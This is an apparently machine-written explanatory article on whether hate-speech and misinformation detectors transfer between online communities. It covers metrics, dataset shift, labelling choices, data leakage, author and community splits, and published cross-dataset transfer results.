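# Testing whether hate speech and misinformation classifiers transfer between online communities

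## Detectors, embeddings and what it means to transfer

Websites that host public discussion use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to find posts that break their rules. A detector is a classifier that labels text as harmful or harmless. Harmful text may be hate speech, which attacks people over part of their identity, such as ethnicity or religion. It may also be misinformation, meaning claims that contradict the scientific consensus, or text that breaks one site's own rules. Developers build a detector by collecting and labeling posts, then adjusting the program until its output matches the labels. The posts often come from a single platform or a single community, a group of people who post in one online place with its own topics and rules, such as a subreddit (a forum within Reddit).

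Few moderators have the time or the labelled posts to build their own detector. The moderator of a boxing forum might be offered one that was trained on comments under newspaper articles and scored well on them. But members of the boxing forum routinely say they will destroy each other, without meaning it. The moderator needs to know whether the detector will still work there, and how to test it before using it on members' posts.

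For years, moderators have used detectors trained on other communities' posts. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored comments for "toxicity" since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), and publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. The service stays active only until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool. One forum owner in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread among users of the Discourse forum software, had no other toxicity tool. Any replacement such owners choose will probably also have been trained on other communities' posts.

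### From text to a probability

A classifier works on numbers, so the text must first be converted into them. A language model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token, which depends on the tokens around it. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) combine these lists into one for the whole text, called its embedding. For most of the models they test, they do this by adding the lists together and rescaling the result. The model's training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar embeddings, so two insults can have similar embeddings even if they share no words.

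*Topological data mapping of online hate speech, misinformation, and general mental health* (Alexander and Wang, 2025) studied 54 Reddit communities. It used an OpenAI model that turns any text of up to about 8,000 tokens into 1,536 numbers, whether the text is a one-line post or dozens of posts joined together.

Logistic regression, a method to which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, devote a chapter, turns the embedding into a probability. It multiplies each number *x* by a weight *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

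z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

p(hateful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If a post has a toy embedding of two numbers, 0.8 and −0.3, and the classifier has weights 2 and 1 and a constant of −0.5, then z = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the probability that the post is hateful is 0.69. The penalty for each labelled post is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For this post, it is 0.37 if the label is hateful and 1.17 if it is harmless. Training finds the weights by adjusting them slightly to reduce the total penalty.

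With more than two classes, the model computes one sum z for each class and divides, a formula known as softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

where K is the number of classes. The probabilities always add up to 1, whatever text goes in. A model that has learned to tell sport from cookery from politics will spread its whole probability over those three when it reads a love letter, because it has no way to answer "none of these". A classifier with this limitation is a closed-set classifier.

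### Scoring a detector

A moderator picks a probability threshold, often 0.5, and the detector flags every post that scores above it. Suppose the forum has 100 posts, of which 20 are hateful, and the detector flags 25.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector catches, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Low precision means that innocent members lose their posts, while low recall leaves hateful posts up. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the detector classifies correctly, is 0.85, only 0.05 more than a detector that never flagged anything would reach.

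The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.667 for the hateful class. For the harmless class, with a precision of 70/75 and a recall of 70/80, it gives 0.903. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.785. It gives the 20 hateful posts as much weight as the 80 harmless ones, so the detector that never flags anything scores only 0.444.

All these numbers depend on the threshold, but ROC AUC does not. It is the probability that a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means every hateful post scores above every harmless one. The table above only narrows the ROC AUC to between 0.66 and 0.97. There are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a hateful and a harmless post. The detector flagged only the hateful post in 1,050 pairs and only the harmless one in 50. In the other 500, both posts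 fell on the same side of the threshold, so the table doesn't show which scored higher.

A detector can rank posts usefully even when it flags them poorly. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested detectors on a representative sample of tweets that native speakers had labelled. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. But about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, which greatly helps a moderator who reviews the highest-scoring tweets first.

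### Linear probes and fine-tuning

Developers can train a linear probe, a small classifier on top of a language model's embeddings, without changing the model itself. This needs little data and computing. For example, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes probes that are logistic regressions on a model's internal activations, each trained on 500 comments, with 50 more to set the threshold. Fine-tuning also trains the language model on the labelled posts, so both the embeddings and the classifier's decision boundary change.

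Fine-tuning can fit a model more closely to its training source than a probe does, which could improve results on familiar posts but worsen them on unfamiliar ones. Cheremetiev and colleagues compared the two methods by training on tweets from accounts of US extremist groups, and found that the result depended on the model. With NV-Embed, an embedding model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), fine-tuning helped more on outside data than on the training collection. On unseen tweets from the same collection, the probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.798 and fine-tuning reached 0.812. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, the probe reached 0.766 and fine-tuning 0.848.

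Fine-tuning E5, a model less than a tenth of that size, raised its score on the extremist tweets from 0.728 to 0.796 but lowered its score on DynaHate, a dataset of posts written to trick a classifier, from 0.624 to 0.589. A good score on familiar posts is therefore weak evidence of which method will transfer better. The "linear probe" in these tests is a small two-layer network, so unlike logistic regression, it can draw a slightly curved boundary.

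### What changes between source and target

A detector's source is the data it learned from, and its target is the different data it has to work on. Here x is a text and y is its label, while p denotes probabilities in the source and q denotes probabilities in the target. Statisticians distinguish three ways q can differ from p, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a formula for each.

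Under covariate shift, the topics and words change but the meaning of the label does not, so q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y | x) = p(y | x). A given post would get the same label in both places. The shift would not harm a detector that had learned p(y | x) exactly, but a real detector is fitted only to the source's posts and extrapolates to posts unlike them. Unfamiliar vocabulary is one visible problem. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) recounts an experiment by van Aken and colleagues in which rare or unknown words appeared in 30% of the toxic comments that detectors missed on Wikipedia and 43% of those they missed on Twitter.

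Prevalence, the share of posts that are harmful, may also change while the language within the harmful and harmless classes stays the same, so that q(y) ≠ p(y) but q(x | y) = p(x | y). This is called prior probability shift or label shift. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) traces this definition, along with that of covariate shift, to Storkey in 2009. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets were hateful on the day they sampled in September 2022, whereas hate makes up between 29% and 54% of the texts in the four datasets that Cheremetiev and colleagues use. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's scores assume a half-and-half mix. Even if the detector works exactly as before, precision drops as harmful posts become rarer, while recall and ROC AUC stay the same.

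Finally, the same text may need a different label in the new community, so that q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). This is concept shift, and it is the change most specific to communities. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 subreddits, gives the example of r/RoastMe, where members ask strangers to mock their looks. Jokes that would earn a warning nearly anywhere else are the purpose of that subreddit. The subreddit for the city of Santa Monica has a rule against calling people "paid shills" merely because they disagree, which a general detector of hate or toxicity would not be trained to apply. Words can also change meaning. Yin and Zubiaga mention "Skype", "Google" and "banana" as ordinary words that some users have turned into code for slurs. A classifier may have seen these words many times in training and still mislabel the text, because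 the correct label has changed.

A detector's name can hide this kind of change. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw's instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition, so its Perspective model learned a broader label than the published definition. Researchers then used Perspective to detect hate speech and political incivility, which differ from toxicity under either definition. When Gervais and colleagues compared its scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress, the F1 score was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold.

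A move to a new community usually brings several of these changes at once, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is too simple for common cases. A test by Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, shows how hard the changes are to separate. They trained a detector on OLID, an English dataset of offensive language, and when they scored it on the English part of another dataset, MLMA, macro-F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.431. They attribute the drop mainly to different annotation standards, since MLMA's makers collected posts by searching for words that name identity groups and counted much indirect prejudice as offensive. That is plausible, but 88% of the MLMA test posts are offensive, against roughly a third in OLID, and a difference that large can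 lower macro-F1 by itself.

The fall of 0.364 is also hard to interpret because even the best detector that Ren and colleagues trained on OLID together with MLMA's own posts reached only 0.538 on the English test set. MLMA is either hard to classify or noisily labelled, and neither is a failure of the imported detector. It is fairer to compare that detector with the target ceiling, the score of a detector trained and tested on the target. The transfer gap is the ceiling minus the imported detector's score. If 0.538 roughly approximates the ceiling, the gap is about 0.11, less than a third of the raw drop.

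### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

Papers on transfer often use "zero-shot" to mean that a model saw no labelled examples of what it is tested on, but what the test covers varies. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), a study of hate speech in 14 languages, uses the term both for detectors transferred from one language to another and for chatbots that answer from a written instruction.

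When a detector is moved, the data changes but the labels stay the same. A detector trained on the source to label posts "hateful" or "not hateful" applies those two labels to the target, with its weights frozen. The MLMA test was of this type, as is the main experiment of Bokaei and colleagues. In that experiment, a model fine-tuned on English reached an F1 of 0.78 on French, against 0.94 for the same model fine-tuned on French. Every post has a correct label, so all the metrics above apply.

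Alexander and Wang's experiment measures resemblance rather than accuracy. They trained a logistic regression to sort Reddit posts into psychiatric conditions, according to the support community each post came from, plus a control group from communities such as r/apple and r/askscience. Then they gave it text from hate speech and misinformation communities. Neither category was among its labels, so it had to place each text under the condition or control group it most resembled, and accuracy on the new categories is undefined. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same behaviour as a hazard, because a closed-set classifier given text from a new category will misfile it under an old one. Alexander and Wang introduce zero-shot classification as comparing a text's embedding with that of a class label, but they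 ran a different procedure.

In the remaining sense, the model receives the name or definition of a category in plain words and has to recognise the category without examples. An early version, which Costache and colleagues credit to Yin and colleagues in 2019, used a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It tested whether the post implied a statement such as "The previous text is about politics", with one statement per category, and kept the most confident answer. Yin and colleagues also separated tests in which some categories had labelled examples from tests in which none did, a distinction missing from many later uses of the word.

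Today the description usually goes into a prompt, and its wording affects the results. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, gave three small language models different definitions of hate speech. On HateCheck, a suite of test sentences, Llama-3 scored a macro-F1 of 0.848 with no definition and 0.767 with the definition from HateCheck's makers, perhaps because the sentences were in its training data. Mistral improved from 0.786 with no definition to 0.817 with a long one that mentioned coded language.

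A prompt can also include a community's own rules, which makes this approach attractive to the moderator of the boxing forum. In Reddit's Rules Hub, AI judges whether a post breaks the intent of a subreddit's rules, and moderators decide whether the tool flags or removes the post. Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). But a model that has the rules may not apply them as the community would. Kachwala and colleagues showed models a comment, the discussion around it and the subreddit's full list of rules, and asked which rule, if any, the comment broke. Half of the comments broke none, so always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 58%.

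## Choosing the labels and splitting the data

Testing a detector on a new community requires labeled posts. The labels can come from people who read and judge the posts, or from decisions that moderators have already made. The method that takes the least work is to label every post by the community it came from, so that everything on a racist forum counts as racist. A detector may do well against one kind of label and badly against another.

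### What a label records

Human annotators apply written definitions that differ between datasets. Yin and Zubiaga describe the guidelines for several popular Twitter datasets. In the Waseem dataset, any use of a sexist or racial slur against a minority counts as hate. Under Davidson's guidelines, an offensive word alone does not make a tweet hateful. HatEval, built for a 2019 competition, covers only hatred of women and immigrants, so a tweet attacking Jews is labeled "not hateful".

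The choice of posts to annotate can also mislead a classifier, even if every label is correct. Abuse makes up at most about 3% of tweets, so dataset makers search for words likely to find it. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, showed that the searches for Waseem had brought in many sexist remarks about women as football commentators. "Commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most closely tied to abuse. When they gave a classifier trained on Waseem 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, it labelled 70% of them abusive, but they judged that at most 5% were. Removing 25 such topic words from the dataset cut the classifier's F1 on Waseem from 0.805 to 0.747.

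Moderators' removals show what a community enforces, so they are suitable labels when a moderator wants a classifier to continue the same enforcement. Researchers collect them by saving comments as they appear and checking a day later which ones Reddit shows as removed. But a removed comment is not always hateful. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) found that moderators across 97 large subreddits also act against pornographic links and abuse of moderators.

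Comments that moderators leave up may still be harmful. Park and colleagues used classifiers to find suspicious comments and paid crowd workers to check them. They estimate that moderators removed only 4.86% of rule-breaking comments in 2016–17 and 10.54% in December 2020. In the earlier period about 6% of comments broke one of the shared norms, so a dataset that treats surviving comments as harmless would mislabel roughly one in sixteen. Moderators were least likely to remove misogyny and inflammatory politics, so a detector that caught misogynistic comments they had missed would be marked wrong on such a dataset.

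### The community as the label

In *A Web of Hate*, Saleem, Dillon and colleagues (2017) wanted to avoid annotation, partly because coders of different races in an earlier study had agreed only 33% of the time on which tweets were racist. They argued that the language of a community formed to denigrate a group shows what hatred of that group looks like. They took 350,851 comments from r/CoonTown, an anti-Black subreddit, about 1.58 million from r/fatpeoplehate and 51,504 from r/TheRedPill, which they chose for its hostility to women. They labeled all of these comments as hateful and random comments from the rest of Reddit as harmless.

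Their main classifier was a logistic regression on the words in each comment, weighted so that words common everywhere mattered little. They tested it by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. For comparison, they trained classifiers on comments they had found by keyword. They picked 30 words typical of a hate subreddit. As hateful examples they gathered 50,000 Reddit comments containing at least one of those words, and as harmless examples 50,000 containing none. They chose the 30 words in three ways, and the table shows the best of the three F1 scores.

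| Test data | Target of the hate | Trained on communities | Best keyword classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Black people | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Reddit | Plus-size people | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Reddit | Women | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Voat | Black people | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Voat | Plus-size people | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Voat | Women | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Web forums | Black people | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Web forums | Women | 0.75 | 0.78 |

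Saleem and colleagues write that the community-trained classifier outperformed the keyword classifier in every case, but the keyword classifier was slightly ahead on web forums hostile to women. The comparison also favours their method, because both classifiers were tested on identifying which comments came from a hate community, and only the community-trained one had been trained on that task.

The community labels were often wrong, too. Saleem and colleagues read the r/CoonTown comments that their classifier had missed and found that most were not racist. One, for example, said that banning internet addresses achieves nothing. Some of the false alarms were racist comments from elsewhere on Reddit, but more were harmless. They conclude that the classifier is probably better at finding hate than its scores suggest. They may be right, but measuring the difference would require a hand-labelled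 sample, which they chose not to make.

The good results on other platforms are weaker evidence of transfer than they look. Voat was a Reddit-like site with a similar user base, and its three hate forums had the same names as the subreddits. For the web forums, the hateful comments came from sites devoted to attacking one group and the harmless ones from a general discussion board on another site, so a classifier could separate many of them by subject alone. When Saleem and colleagues trained on one hate subreddit and tested on another with a different target, F1 fell to between 0.32 and 0.51. Accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

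A classifier trained this way can use anything that sets a community apart, including its topic, jargon and running jokes. *Community-Specific Slang and Entity Detection via Semantic Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives the example of n'Zoth, an old god whom members of the World of Warcraft subreddit often discuss. A classifier could identify that subreddit very well from the god's name without learning anything about how its members treat people.

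Saleem and colleagues partly controlled for topic by replacing the random comments with ones from support communities. The most typical words of r/fatpeoplehate and r/loseit, a weight-loss subreddit, overlap by 0.76 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. The classifier still distinguished the two with an accuracy of 0.85, so it was using more than topic. It could have been relying on jargon, because each class came from a single community.

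In *The bag of communities*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2017) identified abuse in a major online community by measuring how closely its posts resembled those of nine other communities on 4chan, Reddit, Voat and MetaFilter. The method was about 75% accurate with no examples from the target community. With 100,000 posts that human moderators had judged, accuracy rose to 91.18%, better than methods that used only the community's own data. Georgia Tech (2017) presented the work as help for sites that lack enough data of their own. A small forum could immediately use the version that needs no local examples, but it might never collect 100,000 moderated posts.

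Later researchers mostly still looked for hate speech in hate communities but stopped labeling every post there as hateful. *Quantifying How Hateful Communities Radicalize Online Users* (2022) returned to r/CoonTown and r/fatpeoplehate, listed the words that distinguished each from Reddit as a whole, and kept as hate terms only those that were rated highly enough. For *The Peripatetic Hater* (2024), a study of how users move among hate subreddits, one author read ten comments and ten submissions from each candidate to exclude unrelated subreddits. A classifier trained on 50,000 annotated posts then estimated how much of each subreddit's content attacked each group. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) used a post's community as extra information about the post, which raised accuracy and reduced false positives.

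Community labels remain common where a single post is rarely enough to determine the category, as with the psychiatric conditions in Alexander and Wang's study. *Among Us* (2025) identified conspiracy theorists by their activity in conspiracy communities but analysed their writing in mainstream subreddits, which removes the most obvious shortcut, the subject matter of the conspiracy forums.

Researchers can also check a community label by reading a sample of posts, as *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) did. In 94 of 100 random posts from r/teachers, the writer was recognisably a teacher or other school employee. The equivalent share for the student subreddits was 88%, but that sample had only 50 posts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%. A sample of a few hundred posts would narrow that range. Researchers should also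 sample the supposedly harmless communities, since those labels can be wrong too.

### Making label schemes comparable

Before testing a detector on a second dataset, researchers have to translate both sets of labels into a common scheme. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, reduced three datasets to "hate" and "not hate". HatEval already had two labels. Davidson's annotators had voted for hate speech, offensive language or neither. Shubeli and colleagues counted a tweet as hate if most annotators chose hate, or if most chose offensive and at least one chose hate. They labeled a tweet "not hate" if most annotators chose neither, and dropped the remaining offensive tweets.

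Others treat offensive tweets differently. Bokaei and colleagues keep only the hate label and count everything else as not hateful, while Wiegand and colleagues merge all kinds of abuse into one class. The table applies each rule to the same Davidson tweets.

| Annotators' votes | Shubeli and colleagues | Bokaei and colleagues | Wiegand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most say hate | Hate | Hate | Abuse |
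| Most say offensive, at least one says hate | Hate | Not hate | Abuse |
| Most say offensive, none says hate | Dropped | Not hate | Abuse |
| Most say neither | Not hate | Not hate | Not abuse |

The choice changes the size and difficulty of the test. Shubeli and colleagues kept 8,904 of about 24,800 tweets, of which roughly 53% were hate. For 69.8% of the tweets in that hate class, most annotators had chosen "offensive". Under the rule of Bokaei and colleagues, the same collection would contain only about 1,400 hateful tweets, or 6%. Shubeli and colleagues acknowledge that their Davidson results partly measure the detection of offensive language. The tweets they dropped are rude without being hateful, the kind of post that a moderator finds hard to judge. Running the finished detector on them and reporting how many it flags would be an easy extra test.

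Shubeli and colleagues labelled HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, in a way that is inconsistent with Davidson. Three annotators had judged each HateXplain post as hateful, offensive or normal. Shubeli and colleagues dropped posts with an offensive majority and counted every other post without a hate majority as "not hate". This includes posts with no majority, which have exactly one vote for hate. In Davidson, a single vote for hate can make an offensive tweet hateful, so a detector that had learned Davidson's rule perfectly would be penalized on these posts.

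HatEval's annotators did not record which tweets in the "not hate" class attack groups other than women and immigrants, so no relabeling rule can identify them. Researchers can either restrict the test to posts about those two groups or annotate part of HatEval again.

### Random splits and copied posts

A detector's score means little if the test posts were used to train or tune it. Researchers usually prevent this by randomly setting aside one part of the data for testing and another for choosing settings. A stratified split also keeps the share of each class the same in every part. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) used a stratified split, generally in the proportions 70%, 10% and 20%, when it pooled 13 datasets into 83,230 tweets.

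A random split only prevents the same record from appearing in both the training and test sets, so researchers need to remove duplicate texts first. Shubeli and colleagues deleted texts from HatEval's official test set that were already in its training data. They also avoided that test set in their main comparison because tweets with certain hashtags or terms were labeled as hate at different rates in the official training and test sets.

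*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) traced two well-known results on the Waseem dataset to data leaks. One team had too few hateful tweets, so it put three copies of each into the dataset before splitting it. If a random 15% of this enlarged dataset goes into the test set, the chance that both other copies of a hateful test tweet also land there is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. In the other 98% of cases, at least one copy is in the training data, and a program could label the test tweet by looking it up.

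Arango and colleagues put the recall of such a program at only 38%. But 38% is the chance, before the split, that copies of a tweet will end up on both sides (1 − 0.15³ − 0.85³), so the leak is worse than they calculated. When they split the data first and copied only the training tweets, macro-F1 fell from 0.945 to 0.796.

The other team had used labels from the whole dataset to train its word embeddings and held out the test tweets only when training the final classifier. Learning the embeddings from the training tweets alone lowered macro-F1 from 0.931 to 0.731. A linear probe avoids this leak if the embedding model never saw the test labels.

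Choosing the best of several models by their test scores is a milder form of data leakage. Shubeli and colleagues note that this makes their best average ROC AUC of 0.914 optimistic, since no single selection rule averaged above 0.906.

### Splitting by author

If a few people wrote most of the hateful posts, a random split puts their posts in both the training and test data, so the detector can score well by learning their habits. The Waseem dataset is an extreme case: Wiegand and colleagues found that one account had written 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts more than 70% of the sexist ones. Arango and colleagues, who could recover fewer of the tweets, found slightly different proportions. They calculated that a program that recognised only the most prolific racist author and the most prolific sexist author would reach a macro-F1 of 0.87.

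They then put each author's tweets entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The two published methods then had macro-F1 scores of 0.439 and 0.349 on the simpler task of separating hateful tweets from the rest. Some of that drop probably comes from a change of topic. To keep at least 85% of each class in training, they had to leave the main racist author in the training set, so nearly all the hateful test tweets came from other people, who may have written about other things.

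To fix this, Arango and colleagues allowed each author at most 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from Davidson. With still no author in both the training and test sets, the scores rose to 0.784 and 0.758. These scores are hard to trust because the added tweets were all hateful, so a classifier could gain by recognising which dataset a tweet came from. On HatEval, which neither method had trained on, F1 for the hateful class rose from about 0.21 to 0.53 and 0.62. But the share of harmless tweets that the two methods classified correctly fell from about 95% to 42% and 33%, so macro-F1 improved only from 0.47 to 0.52 and 0.54.

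*You Are What You Tweet* (2020) argues that a person's past tweets can be legitimate evidence if a detector uses them deliberately, and objects only to accidental use. A moderator could build such a detector for a forum's regulars. A detector trained elsewhere has no data on those regulars, so a test of transfer needs training and test data with no authors in common. Many datasets omit user identifiers, so this separation is not always possible. HatEval's organisers refused to share their user identifiers, citing privacy law and their view that hate speech detection should focus on language.

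### Splitting by time and by community

Random splits also mix earlier and later posts. If a news story sets off a wave of abuse in March, posts about it will appear in both the training and test sets, and the detector can score well by recognising the story. Training on earlier posts and testing on later ones prevents this and is closer to how a moderator would use the detector. However, the standard behind the labels can change between the two periods. The removal rate that Park and colleagues measured more than doubled in about four years, so a drop in performance on later posts may partly reflect stricter moderators.

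Splitting by date does not help if the language model under the detector was trained on the test posts. Shubeli and colleagues searched the public training data of OLMo, an open language model, and found between a third and three fifths of their benchmark test texts in it, though this does not prove that the model memorised them. As a safer test, they also used machine-written statements from ToxiGen, after removing any that matched the training data. Posts written after the model's training ended would be safer still.

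Splitting by whole community puts all of a community's posts in either the training set or the test set, so the detector cannot score better on the test by having learned that community's jargon or habits. This split most closely imitates moving a detector to a new forum. It matters most when posts are labeled by the community they come from, and each category then needs at least two communities. Saleem and colleagues had one hate subreddit for each target, so their cross-validation on Reddit always tested the classifier on a community it had trained on. With ten hate subreddits for a target, they could have trained on nine, tested on the tenth and repeated this for each. A moderator would learn more about the risk from the lowest of the ten scores than from the average. Since users move among hate subreddits, anyone who posted in both the training and the test communities should also appear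 in only one of the two sets.

The target ceiling needs the same care because it comes from a split within the target community. If the same authors or copied posts appear on both sides of that split, the ceiling will be too high, and an imported detector will seem to transfer worse than it does.

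## Testing a hate speech detector on another dataset

Once the labels of several datasets have been mapped, even roughly, to a shared scheme, researchers can test transfer directly. They set aside test posts in every dataset, train one detector on the rest of each, and run every detector on every test set. Four datasets give four detectors and sixteen scores, which fit in a table with one row per training dataset and one column per test dataset. Bokaei and colleagues used the same design to test transfer between 14 languages.

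On the diagonal of the table, source and target are the same dataset, so these cells hold the target ceilings. The transfer gap from a source s to a target t is a subtraction within one column:

gap(s → t) = score(t → t) − score(s → t)

Both scores come from the same test posts, whereas a difference along a row also reflects how hard each dataset is to classify.

The model, its settings and the tuning effort have to stay the same for the gap to reflect only the training data. The threshold for flagging a post also has to be set on source data, because tuning it on labelled target posts would make the test no longer zero-shot. Training has random elements, such as the order of the posts, so careful studies train each detector several times and average the scores. Researchers often multiply F1 by 100 and report it in points, so 0.812 becomes 81.2.

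### The first tables

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) filled in much of such a table in *All You Need is "Love"*. Their four datasets are Wikipedia comments, some of them personal attacks; the Davidson tweets, with the offensive ones counted as harmless; the Waseem tweets; and a small collection about refugees and Muslims. The table gives macro-F1 in points for one of their models, a neural network. The last two rows give the scores a detector would get by flagging no posts or every post, calculated from each dataset's share of hateful posts.

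| Trained on | Wikipedia | Davidson | Waseem | Refugees and Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 87 | – | – | – |
| Davidson | 11 | 70 | 48 | 51 |
| Waseem | 14 | 28 | 83 | 44 |
| Refugees and Muslims | 13 | 48 | 50 | 81 |
| *Never flags* | 47 | 49 | 41 | 45 |
| *Flags everything* | 10 | 5 | 24 | 15 |

The network trained on Waseem scored 44 on the refugee tweets, 37 points below the ceiling of 81. Only three of the nine transfer scores were higher than the score of a detector that never flags anything. On Wikipedia, all three detectors trained on other datasets did about as badly as one that flags every comment.

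Gröndahl and colleagues also trained three other models on every dataset, including a logistic regression on short runs of letters. When each model was tested on unseen posts from its own source, the four differed by at most 7 points on any dataset. They concluded from these scores that the choice of model matters less than the training data and the labelling criteria. However, they did not train every model on every source for the transfer tests, as Yin and Zubiaga point out, so their table cannot show whether some models transfer better than others.

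Yin and Zubiaga's review covers eight studies from 2018 to 2020. Gröndahl and colleagues found that macro-F1 fell by more than 30 points when they trained detectors on one Twitter dataset and tested them on another. Arango and colleagues found a fall of around 30 points when they trained two well-known methods on the Waseem dataset and tested them on HatEval. Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on each of four Twitter datasets and found falls of between 2 and 30 points when they tested it on the others.

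The drop in score depended heavily on the pair of datasets. Swamy and colleagues' detectors transferred well between OLID and Founta, two Twitter datasets collected with similar search terms. Wiegand and colleagues found three datasets where a detector trained on any one scored above 70 on the other two, while scores involving any other dataset were around 60 or lower.

The studies disagree about which datasets are best to train on. Swamy and colleagues favoured datasets with a large share of abusive posts. Wiegand and colleagues got their best transfer from datasets with the smallest share, and attributed this to less biased sampling and more explicit abuse. Four or five datasets are too few for a study to separate these explanations, since the datasets also differ in size, platform and labels.

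A classifier trained on another dataset can also exceed the target ceiling. Caselli and colleagues trained BERT on their own dataset and tested it on HatEval, where it beat a BERT model trained on HatEval itself, so the transfer gap was negative. They attributed this to their more careful annotation and larger dataset.

### Four datasets of implicit hate

Cheremetiev and colleagues published the scores needed to calculate transfer gaps for newer models. They studied implicit hate, which conveys prejudice through sarcasm, stereotypes or coded terms instead of slurs. Their four datasets come from different sources and label different things as "hate".

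| Dataset | Texts | Share hateful | Origin | Counted as hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC) | 18,666 | 29% | Tweets from accounts of US extremist groups, 2015–2017 | Implicit hate only; explicit hate left out |
| SBIC | 44,781 | 54% | Reddit and Twitter posts | Posts that annotators rated offensive |
| DynaHate | 41,144 | 54% | Texts that people wrote to trick a classifier | Hate |
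| ToxiGen | 9,900 | 38% | Machine-written statements about 13 minorities | High combined toxicity rating from a person and a model |

They started from four general-purpose embedding models: E5 (560 million parameters), Stella (1.5 billion), Jasper (2 billion) and NV-Embed (7 billion). They fine-tuned each one and also trained a linear probe on it, using IHC or SBIC as the source, and averaged five runs. For the ceilings, they trained on all four datasets. These are the results for NV-Embed after fine-tuning on IHC, where its home score was 81.19:

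| Target | Detector from IHC | Target ceiling | Transfer gap | Drop from home score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 76.96 | 87.02 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| DynaHate | 72.62 | 90.39 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| ToxiGen | 84.84 | 86.70 | 1.9 | −3.7 |

Ren and colleagues define transfer loss as the drop from a detector's score on its home dataset. By this measure, the detector improved by 3.7 points when it moved from IHC to ToxiGen. It scored higher because ToxiGen is an easier dataset, so the gain doesn't show that it handles machine-written statements better than the tweets it learned from. A detector trained on ToxiGen scores slightly higher still. SBIC and DynaHate are also easier than IHC, so the drop on each is less than half the actual loss.

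The gap on ToxiGen is small enough to be partly chance. If both scores come from ToxiGen's 940 test statements, the detectors' accuracies of 85.12% and 86.87% differ by about 16 statements. Averaging five training runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test statements, because every run is tested on the same ones.

The other embedding models had larger gaps after fine-tuning on IHC. The table below shows each model's gap from its own fine-tuned ceiling.

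| Model | Home score | Gap on SBIC | Gap on DynaHate | Gap on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 79.58 | – | 27.2 | 11.2 |
| Stella | 79.70 | 14.2 | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Jasper | 81.68 | 13.2 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| NV-Embed | 81.19 | 10.1 | 17.8 | 1.9 |

E5 has no figure for SBIC because its published macro-F1 is probably a misprint. The score and its standard deviation are identical to Stella's, and the score is far above E5's own accuracy.

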